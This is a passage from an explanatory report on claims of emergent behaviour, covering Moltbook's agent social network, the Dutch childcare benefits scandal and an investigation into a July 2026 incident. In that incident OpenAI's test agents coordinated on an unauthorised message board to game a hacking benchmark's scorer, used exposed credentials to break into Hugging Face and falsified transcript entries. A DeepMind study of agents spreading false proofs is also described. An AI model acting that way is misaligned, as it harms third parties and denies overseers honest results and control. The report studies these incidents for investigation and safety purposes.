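| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
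| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humans | Undecided | 7.2-fold | Human |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret language | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the themes began with an agent that Li classed as autonomous, but the timing suggests human involvement in only three cases. For hostility to humans, Li relies on the theme's decline after the outage, arguing that people had to reconnect before they could promote it. But talk of "my human" also fell sharply, and Li attributes that theme to a suggestion in Moltbook's instructions that agents share something they had helped their human with. All six themes became rarer, perhaps because the more than 37,000 agents that first posted late in the study wrote about other things.

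The first post on a theme may also have had little influence on the later ones. Li counts 14,783 items about consciousness, using keywords as broad as "existence". Moltbook's instructions suggested starting a discussion about life as an agent. OpenClaw's standard personality file, at least in a later version that Lewis quotes, begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Many agents could therefore have written about consciousness without being asked by their owners or reading each other's posts. The theme would then resemble the letter A, which individual agents in the naming game preferred even without interacting.

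### Irregular machines and regular instructions

An agent doesn't have to post every time it wakes. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) reports that Moltbook's instructions told agents to check the site every 30 minutes, not every four hours. Agents in Li's autonomous class posted a median of 11.3 times a day, which also suggests a cycle shorter than four hours.

If an agent posts with probability *p* at each check, independently of what it did before, the coefficient of variation of the intervals between its posts is √(1 − *p*) over a long record. An agent that posts at a quarter of its checks has a value of 0.87 and would be classed as undecided on Li's scale, even though nobody prompts it. Random skipping alone doesn't raise the long-run value above 1, but other interruptions can. Lewis mentions laptops that shut down and owners who use up their paid model allowance.

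Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still running after forty days. Of these, 99 had irregular timing, yet many acted several times a minute, and the busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, which is faster than any person could type. These figures don't directly refute Li, because they include comments and use a lower threshold for irregularity, but they show that the timing of automated accounts can be very irregular.

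Lewis found the same in an agent called Dominus, which once posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Dominus seems to have written the post that Li identifies as the first about consciousness, since Li says that post discusses error correction in several fields and Lewis cites a Dominus post with a matching title. Software was evidently publishing the comments, but a person could still have chosen the subject of the post.

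Regular timing is equally poor evidence that nobody is instructing an agent. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook every 20 minutes and had them follow a seven-step checklist each time. An agent like this could post at perfectly regular intervals while following people's instructions exactly.

Owners can also influence posts they never asked for. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, compared posts by 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on Twitter, using 43 features such as topics, emotions and sentence length. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users, even when the owner hadn't written a public description for the agent. Luo and colleagues think that agents pick up these traits from everyday work with their owners, but they couldn't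 see the private configuration files, so some owners may have specified the traits deliberately. This kind of influence falls well short of dictating a post, and the timing test can't detect it.

### A spontaneous society or an illusion

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,269 agents over nine days and came to two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. The first is that agents "spontaneously" developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. The religion Crustafarianism had five tenets and a lobster god, but only 153 posts and 51 subscribers. Agents were rarely hostile to humans, with 646 hostile posts and 13,644 friendly ones.

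Much of the evidence for these institutions is keyword counts. The agents mentioned governance almost 100,000 times, which shows that they used political vocabulary but not that they governed anything. Zhang and colleagues themselves leave open whether the agents were coordinating around shared beliefs or reproducing patterns from their training data.

Zhang and colleagues' second conclusion is that the society was an "illusion of sociality". Of 148,273 pairs of agents in which one had replied to the other, only 4.1% had replies in both directions. The figure was 1.1% in Li's data and 3.3% in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, while Li gives 20–30% as typical of human networks. Zhang and colleagues also found that 88.8% of comments responded to a post instead of to another comment, and that almost half of the site's communities became inactive within an hour of being created.

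Low reciprocity is evidence against a society built on relationships, but it doesn't show who was acting. Other findings are more relevant to that question. About 13.7% of the agents showed signs of coordination, such as numbered names or duplicate posts, and one operation published the same cryptocurrency text 2,411 times under 136 names. Activity also peaked during North American and European business hours, which Zhang and colleagues take as indirect evidence that people ran most agents interactively. But unattended agents would show the same pattern if they ran on computers that their owners switched off at night.

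Three of the four highest-scoring posts listed by Zhang and colleagues urged agents towards autonomy. They came from the accounts SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan. Li found that these three accounts and a fourth posted 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers that the accounts were coordinated, although their comments were too varied to establish that a single operator ran them. The most popular calls for machine freedom may therefore have come from a spam operation, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on the coefficient of variation.

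Agents did influence one another in at least one case. Lewis follows the spread of *isnād*, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars use to check whether a saying of the Prophet is authentic. An agent called AI-Noon, which worked for a Muslim household in Singapore, explained the idea in a comment on 29 January. Another agent, eudaemon_0, began using it as a model for checking whether software was safe. By 8 February, 4,618 items by other agents contained the word, and over two-thirds of them named neither agent. eudaemon_0 replied directly to AI-Noon only eight times, so their exchange would barely show up in a count of reciprocal pairs. Owners may have encouraged the word's use, and AI-Noon's setup already included religious material. But of all the patterns on the site, this one is the most likely to have emerged from agents reading each other's posts.

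### What "it emerged" claims here

When someone says that Crustafarianism emerged among the agents, they imply that no person told an agent to found it. As with the official who calls a city's segregation emergent, records could prove the claim wrong. The relevant records are the owner's messages to the agent that wrote the founding post, earlier versions of the agent's personality file, and Moltbook's logs of which program sent the post. If the owner had written "start a religion" to the agent, the claim would be false. Li was trying to test the claim without access to any of these records.

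Resnick's students and many of Moltbook's readers made the same mistake of deciding who was in charge before looking. The students expected a leader behind patterns that had none, while the readers assumed that nobody was behind posts that people may have told the AI agents to write.

Even if the records showed that nobody had given such an order, we still wouldn't know why the agents wrote about a lobster god. Each agent might have produced similar text by itself, given its training and a site named after moulting. To show that the religion emerged from interaction, someone would have to trace how agents took up and changed one another's ideas, as Lewis does for *isnād*.

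### The five questions

Most of the posts are real, but descriptions of them are often exaggerated. "Agents founded a religion" is accurate if it means that their accounts published tenets and gained a few dozen subscribers. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers over 4 million posts from Moltbook's first eight months and finds many of the statistical regularities seen in human communities. Those regularities describe the activity as a whole, so we can't tell from them which accounts people were directing.

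Nobody has derived the religion or the manifestos from the agents' rules. Controlled experiments on groups of agents can exclude human prompting, but they use different instructions from Moltbook's. Zerhoudi and colleagues come closest to a derivation, for simpler behaviour. They found that agents carried out the steps in Moltbook's checklist and ignored most advice outside it, which helps explain why they commented so much and voted so little.

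The checklist also provides the best evidence of what would have changed the outcome, because the number of posts per day halved after Moltbook redesigned it in early March. The only such evidence about the viral themes comes from the outage, which changed too many things at once to isolate a cause.

The main rival explanation is that humans directed the agents. This is established for a few posts and likely for the coordinated accounts, but it remains an open question for most of the site. Shared instructions and training data could also explain what the agents did, even if every owner had left their agent alone.

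Fewer than one post in 200 was hostile, and people had ordered at least some such posts, which helps answer whether machines had turned against people. Neither Li nor Zhang and colleagues establish who was behind the purge manifesto. Luo and colleagues found that 34.6% of the agents had revealed personal information about their owners, such as their health or finances. To find out why an agent did this, its owner needs the agent's files and the log of what it had read before it posted.

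## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was attacked by agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking skills. Unlike the people who studied Moltbook, outside investigators of this attack could see what people had told the agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research.

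They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and the reasoning the agents wrote down before acting, and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

### From a request for help to an attack

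The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called the flag, and its instructions forbid any other method. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

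All the agents fetched software from the same internal store, where they could see traces of one another. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages there and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so hundreds of them began looking for ways to fool the scorer. On 10 July, one found working login details for Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find records of other test runs that would show how the scoring worked. After a first success early on 11 July, agents abandoned other projects to join in,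 and about 700 eventually took part. Early the next day, many agents stopped running at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Impossible tasks and an imaginary check

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. They didn't intend this. Wijk and colleagues think that impossible tasks lead agents to search widely for ways to cheat. They found that the agents that began exploring the shared store had usually been given impossible tasks.

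Impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. If OpenAI spread the tasks evenly, several thousand agents had impossible ones, but only about 1,200 used the board. The investigators couldn't compare the agents that joined with those that had impossible tasks and never joined, because OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board or shown signs of taking part in the break-in.

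The evidence for the false belief about scoring is stronger, if "belief" means something that agents repeatedly wrote down and acted on. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen the calculated flag, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their own. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI wasn't running the check that the agents were guarding against, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the calculated flag.

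To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
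| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The model labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of them and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. The investigators had no time to check the labels closely, and they find the two motives hard to tell apart.

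An agent that knew how OpenAI scored the test would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. But it could still have cheated by submitting the calculated flag, and OpenAI might have mistaken the result for skill. The agents' false belief about the scoring therefore explains why their cheating turned into an attack, but not why they were willing to cheat.

### A message board that came back

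The board let one agent's discovery reach all the others. Wijk and colleagues could trace messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them. Of the 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack, about 20% were taking part before one of them demonstrated a first way in. Soon afterwards, over 90% were taking part.

The board also let agents do experiments that none of them could do alone. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't learn how OpenAI scored that answer. Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had stopped, when only other agents could benefit from it.

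Conventions formed on the board, as they did in the naming game, but here the investigators could look for the inventors. On 9 July, one agent created a mailbox for messages addressed to it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created its own mailbox, apparently independently, because the board's main list had become too long. This mailbox gradually attracted replies. About eight hours after it was created, an agent inspected a third agent's mailbox and decided to adopt "this new convention", which is the earliest clear case of copying that the investigators found.

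The agents had already used a board in June, which OpenAI erased on 6 July by switching to a fresh copy of the software store. Within a day of the first new agents starting, some were exchanging messages again, so erasing the old messages had achieved little while agents could still leave new ones. The agent that founded the main board didn't know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier, so the communication seems unlikely to have depended on a single unusually inventive agent.

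### A coordinator that nobody appointed

Ten hours after the main board began, an agent joined that had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and it began dividing up the work of fooling the scorer. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, with its share falling from around 20% on 9 July to around 5% on 11 July. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with it, sometimes through other agents. The percentages are uncertain because they come from comparing counts made with two different methods.

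This agent sent some assignments during the attack but wasn't one of its main coordinators. The board's founder apparently began the search for login details, and a second agent found them. A third agent, which made an important advance on the afternoon of 11 July, then directed many of the others.

The attack is still emergent in the sense used throughout this report, because it came from the agents' interaction and none of them carried it out alone. The coordinator's position also arose from that interaction. Nobody had given it authority over the other agents, but it gained influence because it had a large budget and the founder's notes, and because other agents did what it asked. The attack fits less well with the narrower use of "emergent" for order that nobody commands, because several agents commanded parts of it, though none commanded the whole.

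The records don't show whether the attack needed its coordinators. Nobody ran a test like the one with a single car on the ring road, by stopping one coordinator and leaving the other agents running. An AI model identified the attack's eleven most important coordinators. All eleven had stopped by early on 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. But many other agents stopped at the same time, and the attack had found little about the scorer, so either could also explain the fall.

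### Helping peers, and what training may have taught

Agents often shared tools and findings that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues noticed none that tried to use the others' work without contributing. Some agreed to experiments that would almost certainly make them fail, and in one exchange an agent could go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

These sacrifices were often smaller than they seem, because many volunteers thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One with a very large budget left wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Agents assigned to recruit volunteers pressured others, one of which concluded that it should "obey collective". An agent could therefore volunteer out of kindness, calculation or obedience. Helping peers explains the sharing better than it explains the attack, since only 21 of the 100 agents gave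 it as a reason for joining.

One researcher pointed out that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. The investigators couldn't follow this up because they had agreed with OpenAI not to examine how the behaviour arose in training. They also couldn't run HPIM, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the model.

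OpenAI has said that from May, agents were using unauthorised message boards during training. If this raised their scores, training could have reinforced the habit, but Wijk and colleagues present no evidence about this. As with the Llama agents that favoured M, the agents' interactions explain how a tendency spread through the group, but its source in training remains unknown.

A single decision can have several causes. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent cited the broken test and the group's behaviour, but a different model might not have treated either as a good enough reason.

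### Hive mind, swarm or tribe

Popular accounts have described the agents as a hive mind, a swarm or a tribe. A hive mind would have little need to ask itself questions, but the agents posted over 19,000 questions and requests. They also overwrote each other's work and complained about it. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. The hive mind description does fit how easily they understood messages that seem too short to make sense, but this doesn't require a shared mind. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have understood each other because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

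Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warns that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't "swarm" and escape from their test environments. "Swarm" fits how quickly agents joined the attack, often with little thought about whether joining would help them. But the word may also suggest a crowd following simple rules without leaders, whereas these agents had assignments, project owners and a right of veto. The veto didn't always work. For example, one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead.

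"Tribe" suggests loyalty to the group, which fits the agents' sacrifices and their talk of "the collective". But nearly all the agents in the sample of 100 expected to learn something about the scorer that might help them too. Loyalty also had limits. One agent refused to join what it called malicious activity. Another, which was probably taking part in the attack itself, vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hacked account because it considered this social engineering.

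The agents were more like an improvised research organisation than a hive mind, with several managers, a division of labour and disputes over who was in charge of what. Even this description leaves out the impossible tasks and the missing check, and someone who hears only that a hive mind attacked Hugging Face has no reason to look for them.

### Cheating and resistance at Google DeepMind

Very few of OpenAI's agents resisted, but resistance was more common in at least one other group. For *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (September 2026), Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in a form that a program could check. The agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had a shared library, a messaging system and a public board. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told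 not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers wanted to see how the agents would collaborate, not whether they would cheat.

The cheating began when the agents reached harder conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the checking program, the trick spread through the shared library, and within 27 minutes all the remaining problems had false proofs. About a quarter of the agents resisted by auditing the false proofs, boycotting the work or filing complaints. tbreak reports that no human had prompted this. Nobody was monitoring the complaint box, and the cheating continued.

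Most of the agents didn't cheat, yet false proofs took over every remaining problem. To predict what the group produces, we would therefore need to know not just how often a single agent cheats, but also how quickly a cheat spreads and whether objectors can stop it.

The study supports some of the explanations of the Hugging Face attack. As in the attack, the agents cheated when they couldn't readily solve their tasks, and the cheating spread through a shared store of findings. The model came from another company, so OpenAI's training methods can't be the only ones that produce agents willing to cheat. The agents also didn't need a false belief about scoring in order to cheat, since the flaw in DeepMind's checker was real. This fits the view that OpenAI's agents would have cheated even without their false belief, though they might not have attacked anyone.

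Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes DeepMind's result as the emergence of specialised roles, with cheaters and non-cheaters. This description doesn't explain why some agents cheated and others didn't. All the agents ran on the same model, so the model alone doesn't determine which of them cheated. Chance, the problems they were working on and the messages they had read could each have affected this. In an item about another message board used by OpenAI's agents, Import AI also calls emergent communication one of the most worrying features of that case and the Hugging Face attack. DeepMind's researchers had given their agents several ways to communicate, so the cheating spread without the agents having to invent one.

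Resistance may depend partly on having a way to complain. Wijk and colleagues searched their transcripts and found only three to six instances in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. Some of these agents saw no easy way to do so, while others didn't regard it as their task. But the models, tasks and instructions also differed between the two cases, and DeepMind's study follows a single group. A fair test would run the same agents with and without a way to complain.

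### Are agents that talk easier to explain?

Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conversable Complexity* that systems rich enough for complex behaviour to emerge are usually too opaque to question, but that groups of language-model agents are an exception. Each model remains opaque, but the agents communicate in natural language, so researchers can read their exchanges and ask them why they acted. Researchers can also edit an agent's memory or notes and replay events to see what changes.

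The Hugging Face investigation partly supports this. The agents repeatedly wrote down their false belief about the scorer, which would have been very hard to infer from their actions alone. They tried to alter the record of their actions but showed no sign of disguising their reasoning. The records were also fairly complete. When Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random, an AI model found the exact point where an agent had written the message in 93 cases, and a likely source in 6 of the others.

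The investigators could read the messages, but many were strings of abbreviations that made sense only to someone who knew what the writer had been doing. They thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects until their third visit to OpenAI, when they learned that it was part of the coordinator's name.

In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents with a limited budget for communication develop compressed codes that newcomers must learn. A newcomer can ask its partner what a symbol means or request the message in English, sometimes with the single word "plain?". Newcomers that could see more of the earlier exchanges asked far fewer questions about terms whose meaning they could work out from the terms' parts. This supports Najarro and colleagues while the agents are still running. Investigators who arrive afterwards have the codes but may have no agent to ask, as with HPIM. Even if they could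 ask, a model's account of its own reasoning might be wrong.

The records can also be false or incomplete. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests among these falsifications, but couldn't rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity.

The main difficulty was the amount of text. A single transcript often ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than they could check thoroughly. One analysis missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it didn't make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious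 and deceptive. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

Najarro and colleagues are right that plain language helps, especially for claims that a person can check by reading a few messages, such as who first asked for help. The counts of motives are less reliable because they depend on a model's reading of many long transcripts, and a group of agents can write far more than anyone can read, even in plain language.

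### The five questions

Early descriptions of the attack were partly wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* described the agents as trying to steal test solutions, but the later investigation found that most were mainly looking for information about the scorer. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions. The count of 700 participating agents is based on an AI model's labels, and some of those agents may have taken part only briefly.

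The investigators have a sequence of recorded steps, from the request for help to the break-in, but nobody has derived the attack from the agents' rules or reproduced it. The sequence is a mechanism in the broader sense that applies to one-time events. It is better than a how-possibly explanation because the messages show that many of the steps took place.

Several changes might have prevented the attack, such as giving the agents solvable tasks, correct information about the scoring and separate software stores, but nobody has tested them. Separate stores would have stopped these agents from finding each other the way they did, though some also exchanged files through outside services.

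The instructions that the investigators describe make it unlikely that a human ordered the attack on Hugging Face, and the spread of assignments is evidence against a single ringleader. Training may already have taught the agents to seek each other out and obey requests, in which case the board only let them act on an existing habit.

These records explain fairly well why the agents chose Hugging Face. The agents hoped it held information about the scorer, and someone had left working login details exposed on the internet. The records don't show whether the next model will do the same. Who at OpenAI should be held responsible for the attack depends on decisions about safeguards, which the investigation didn't cover.

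### What a root-cause investigation needs

Before the investigation began, METR had set out what a full explanation of such an incident would require. The Decoder reports that METR wants to know whether particular runs of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful behaviour, reinforced the misconduct. METR also wants to know whether the behaviour appeared suddenly and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its causes.

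| What METR wants investigators to have | What Wijk and colleagues had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used for analysis, but not HPIM |
| Complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct the incident | A little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
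| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because training was out of scope |
| Ablation tests, which remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes | Nothing, for the same reason |

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. It has reason to want more of them, because its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents at four companies in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. For the Hugging Face attack, investigators could run an ablation test by retraining the model without the training runs in which agents had used message boards. If the resulting model no longer looked for other agents when its task was impossible, that would be good evidence that the habit came from those runs.

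## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the duty to explain

Official inquiries have examined who should answer for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack didn't examine who at OpenAI should answer for that attack. Nearly all the agents in the Dutch case were people, including legislators, tax officials, ministers and judges, but a self-learning program helped decide whom to check.

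The Netherlands introduced a childcare allowance in 2005. The tax authorities pay part of a family's childcare costs in advance and work out the exact entitlement later. The family pays the rest, called the personal contribution. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a low-income family can receive up to 96% of its costs, while a high-income family receives 33.3%.

According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, the authorities judged 25,000 to 35,000 people guilty of malice or gross negligence between 2012 and 2019, mostly over childcare allowance. A later random check found that 94% of these judgements were unjustified by present-day criteria, because officials had no clear evidence, hadn't properly recorded a reason or hadn't told the parents the grounds. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

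### How a small error became a large debt

In 2004, the Council of State, which advises on Dutch bills, recommended a hardship clause that would let the tax authorities depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, effectively arguing that the authorities had to work like a machine and that exceptions would interfere with this. Parliament passed the law without the clause.

The law didn't explicitly require parents to repay a whole year's allowance because of one mistake. The tax authorities chose to read it that way in 2009, when they suspected fraud at several childminding agencies. The State Advocate, the government's lawyer, had advised them to assess each case individually. He saw room for reducing the allowance in proportion, but said the strict reading could be argued. The authorities later applied the strict reading to administrative errors too, such as a missing signature.

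Suppose a low-income parent has childcare costs of €10,000, receives an allowance of €9,600, and pays only €360 of the €400 still owed. Professor Marseille, a legal expert who testified to the inquiry, described a proportionate alternative, under which a parent who couldn't account for 10% of the contribution would lose 10% of the allowance.

| | Strict reading | Proportionate reading |
|---|---|---|
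| Amount reclaimed | €9,600 | €960 |
| Above €3,000? | Yes, so officials presume malice or gross negligence | No |
| Repayment | €400 a month for 24 months | A monthly amount that depends on her finances |
| If she still owes money after two years | Officials can keep collecting, and may seize her car or force the sale of her home | She stops paying instalments, but officials can deduct the debt from benefits and tax refunds for three more years |

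The strict reading thus increased the debt and pushed it over a threshold that removed the protection for people who couldn't pay. A high-income parent with the same childcare costs would have had to repay €3,330, so the poorest families ended up with the largest debts, although no rule singled them out.

It is unclear whether the €3,000 threshold was established practice. Amnesty International says it was, but the Dutch House of Representatives found it in a 2016 memo as a proposal for quickly clearing 7,000 requests for repayment plans, and couldn't establish what happened to the proposal. A 2019 memo does show that the authorities used some financial threshold, and according to another memo, they had rejected about two-thirds of requests for repayment plans for supposed malice or gross negligence.

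The courts made the strict reading harder to abandon. In July 2011 the Council of State, which is also the highest administrative court, ruled that a parent had no right to any allowance because the childcare contract didn't state the hourly price, the number of hours or the duration. In late 2012, state secretary Frans Weekers wanted to ask one group of parents for only their missing contributions, but officials cited a new ruling and told him that he couldn't legally do so. The tax authorities had asked the courts to confirm their interpretation, and then treated the confirmation as a reason they couldn't change it.

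Marseille thinks the court would have accepted a milder reading if the authorities had proposed one early. Professor Zijlstra, who analysed the rulings for the inquiry, considers this possible but unlikely. The Council of State changed its interpretation in October 2019, and the cabinet introduced proportionate repayments in December. The court apologised to parents in 2021, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

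### How officials chose whom to check

The strict reading posed little risk to parents whose records nobody checked. Checks increased after the media reported in 2013 that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to claim other benefits. The tax authorities received €25 million for extra monitoring, but had to recover that amount every year by cutting incorrect payments.

In the same year, the authorities adopted the risk classification model. It was trained on past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application points for several dozen indicators. The authorities automatically approved applications with low scores and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who didn't learn what had raised the score.

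One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using this indicator was discriminatory and had gone on from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship didn't amount to using nationality as a risk factor. This is hard to accept, because scoring people on whether they have Dutch citizenship is still scoring them by nationality.

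The model's training may have reinforced the bias. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 applicants, and 10% of each group make mistakes. If officials check 200 people in the first group and 100 in the second, they will find about 20 mistakes in the first and 10 in the second. A program that treats every unchecked application as correct will rate the first group as twice as risky and send more of its members to be checked. A program trained only on checked applications will estimate the same 10% error rate for both groups. This is a how-possibly explanation, and whether it applies depends on how the tax authorities recorded the applications they hadn't checked.

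Officials also selected parents without the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. A team known as CAF investigated childcare organisations, and the authorities then stopped the allowances of whole groups of their customers. In the CAF 11 case, which involved 287 parents, they did this even though investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the organisation. Senior officials discussed this approach as "80% wrong/20% correct", but the Dutch House of Representatives found no data to support the figures.

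### What "the harm emerged from the system" explains

The harm was emergent in the sense that no part of the system produced it alone. The model could select a parent for a check, but it took the strict reading of the law to turn €40 into a debt of €9,600, and that reading applied only once an official had found an error. If objections had worked properly, many parents could have had the decision reversed. Saying only that the harm "emerged from the system" leaves out all of this, and a listener might reasonably assume that the model was mainly to blame.

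The dates suggest otherwise, since the tax authorities adopted the strict reading four years before the model. The CAF team also chose its targets separately from the model, and Amnesty International doesn't claim that the model caused all the harm. No one needed a simulation to derive a family's debt, so the debt wasn't weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. It was also foreseeable. The Council of State had anticipated extreme cases in 2004, and four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble.

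### Emergent bias

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum used "emergent" in a different sense in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They distinguished three kinds of bias. Pre-existing bias comes from society or the designers' attitudes, technical bias comes from technical limitations, and emergent bias appears only when people use the finished system. Emergent bias can arise because society has changed or because the users differ from those the designers had in mind. One of their examples is a cash machine with written instructions in a neighbourhood where most people can't read.

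Their term depends on when the bias arises, not on whether the parts interact. The citizenship indicator doesn't fit it because it was part of the model's design. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) reports that a second parliamentary inquiry concluded that the unequal checks on some groups were "no coincidence" and followed from how the authorities applied risk selection. Unequal treatment of this kind is closer to pre-existing bias.

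The idea fits one aspect of the case better. The tax authorities described the model as a tool for detecting inaccurate applications, which may contain only honest mistakes. Officials then used its scores in a campaign against fraud, where a mistake could count as evidence of dishonesty. But the authorities had built the model during that campaign and for their own use, so they can hardly claim they didn't expect it to be used there.

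### Many hands and the use of emergence as an excuse

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to find anyone responsible for the result. Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing, where people can also blame the computer.

In the Dutch case, for example, the Ministry of Social Affairs was responsible for the policy on childcare allowance, and the tax authorities, under the Ministry of Finance, carried it out. In late 2014, tax officials proposed reclaiming only the missing contribution. Eric Wiebes, Weekers's successor at Finance, supported the idea, but officials at Social Affairs opposed it, and Wiebes gave it no further thought. When members of parliament asked the social affairs minister, Lodewijk Asscher, about the large repayments that year, he referred them to Finance.

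Calling the harm emergent may therefore seem to excuse everybody, because if the whole system caused it, each person involved can blame the others. The Dutch House of Representatives heard several such explanations, including that the courts had approved the practice and that several ministries shared responsibility. Its committee accepted that these factors had delayed a solution but rejected them as excuses.

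However, a system-level account can also make excuses harder if it specifies who could have changed which part. The committee listed ten occasions on which ministers or senior officials could have decided differently, including these four.

| When | Who | What they could have done | What they had been told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Cabinet and parliament | Included a hardship clause | The Council of State had recommended one |
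| 2009 | Tax authorities | Reclaimed in proportion | The State Advocate saw room for it |
| 2014–2015 | Wiebes and Asscher | Proposed an end to full repayment | Tax officials were worried about the consequences |
| March 2017 | Managers of the benefits department | Compensated the CAF 11 parents | Their own technical coordinator had recommended it |

This only partly answers the charge that emergence leaves nobody to blame. A minister who could have stopped the repayments didn't necessarily cause them, just as the car that ended the jam on the ring road didn't necessarily cause it. Blame also depends on what the minister knew and had a duty to find out. Weekers told the committee under oath that he hadn't known that officials were stopping the allowances of whole groups of parents before investigating them individually. An account of how the parts interacted can't establish whether that is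 true, so the committee also needed memos and witnesses.

Some of the harm came from a deliberate plan rather than from the accidental effects of separate decisions. In late 2013, the Ministry of Social Affairs planned to force poor-quality childminding agencies out of business, partly by stopping payments to parents whose records contained errors. The plan called them "parents committing fraud", although it also stated that most agencies had inaccuracies in their contracts or timesheets. Asscher approved the plan but says he didn't realise what it would mean for parents. Calling this harm emergent would hide the fact that the ministry chose this approach and put it in writing.

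The committee's own account has gaps too. Its task didn't include examining lower-ranking officials or risk profiles that used nationality, so the account doesn't identify who put the citizenship indicator into the model.

### "Why me?"

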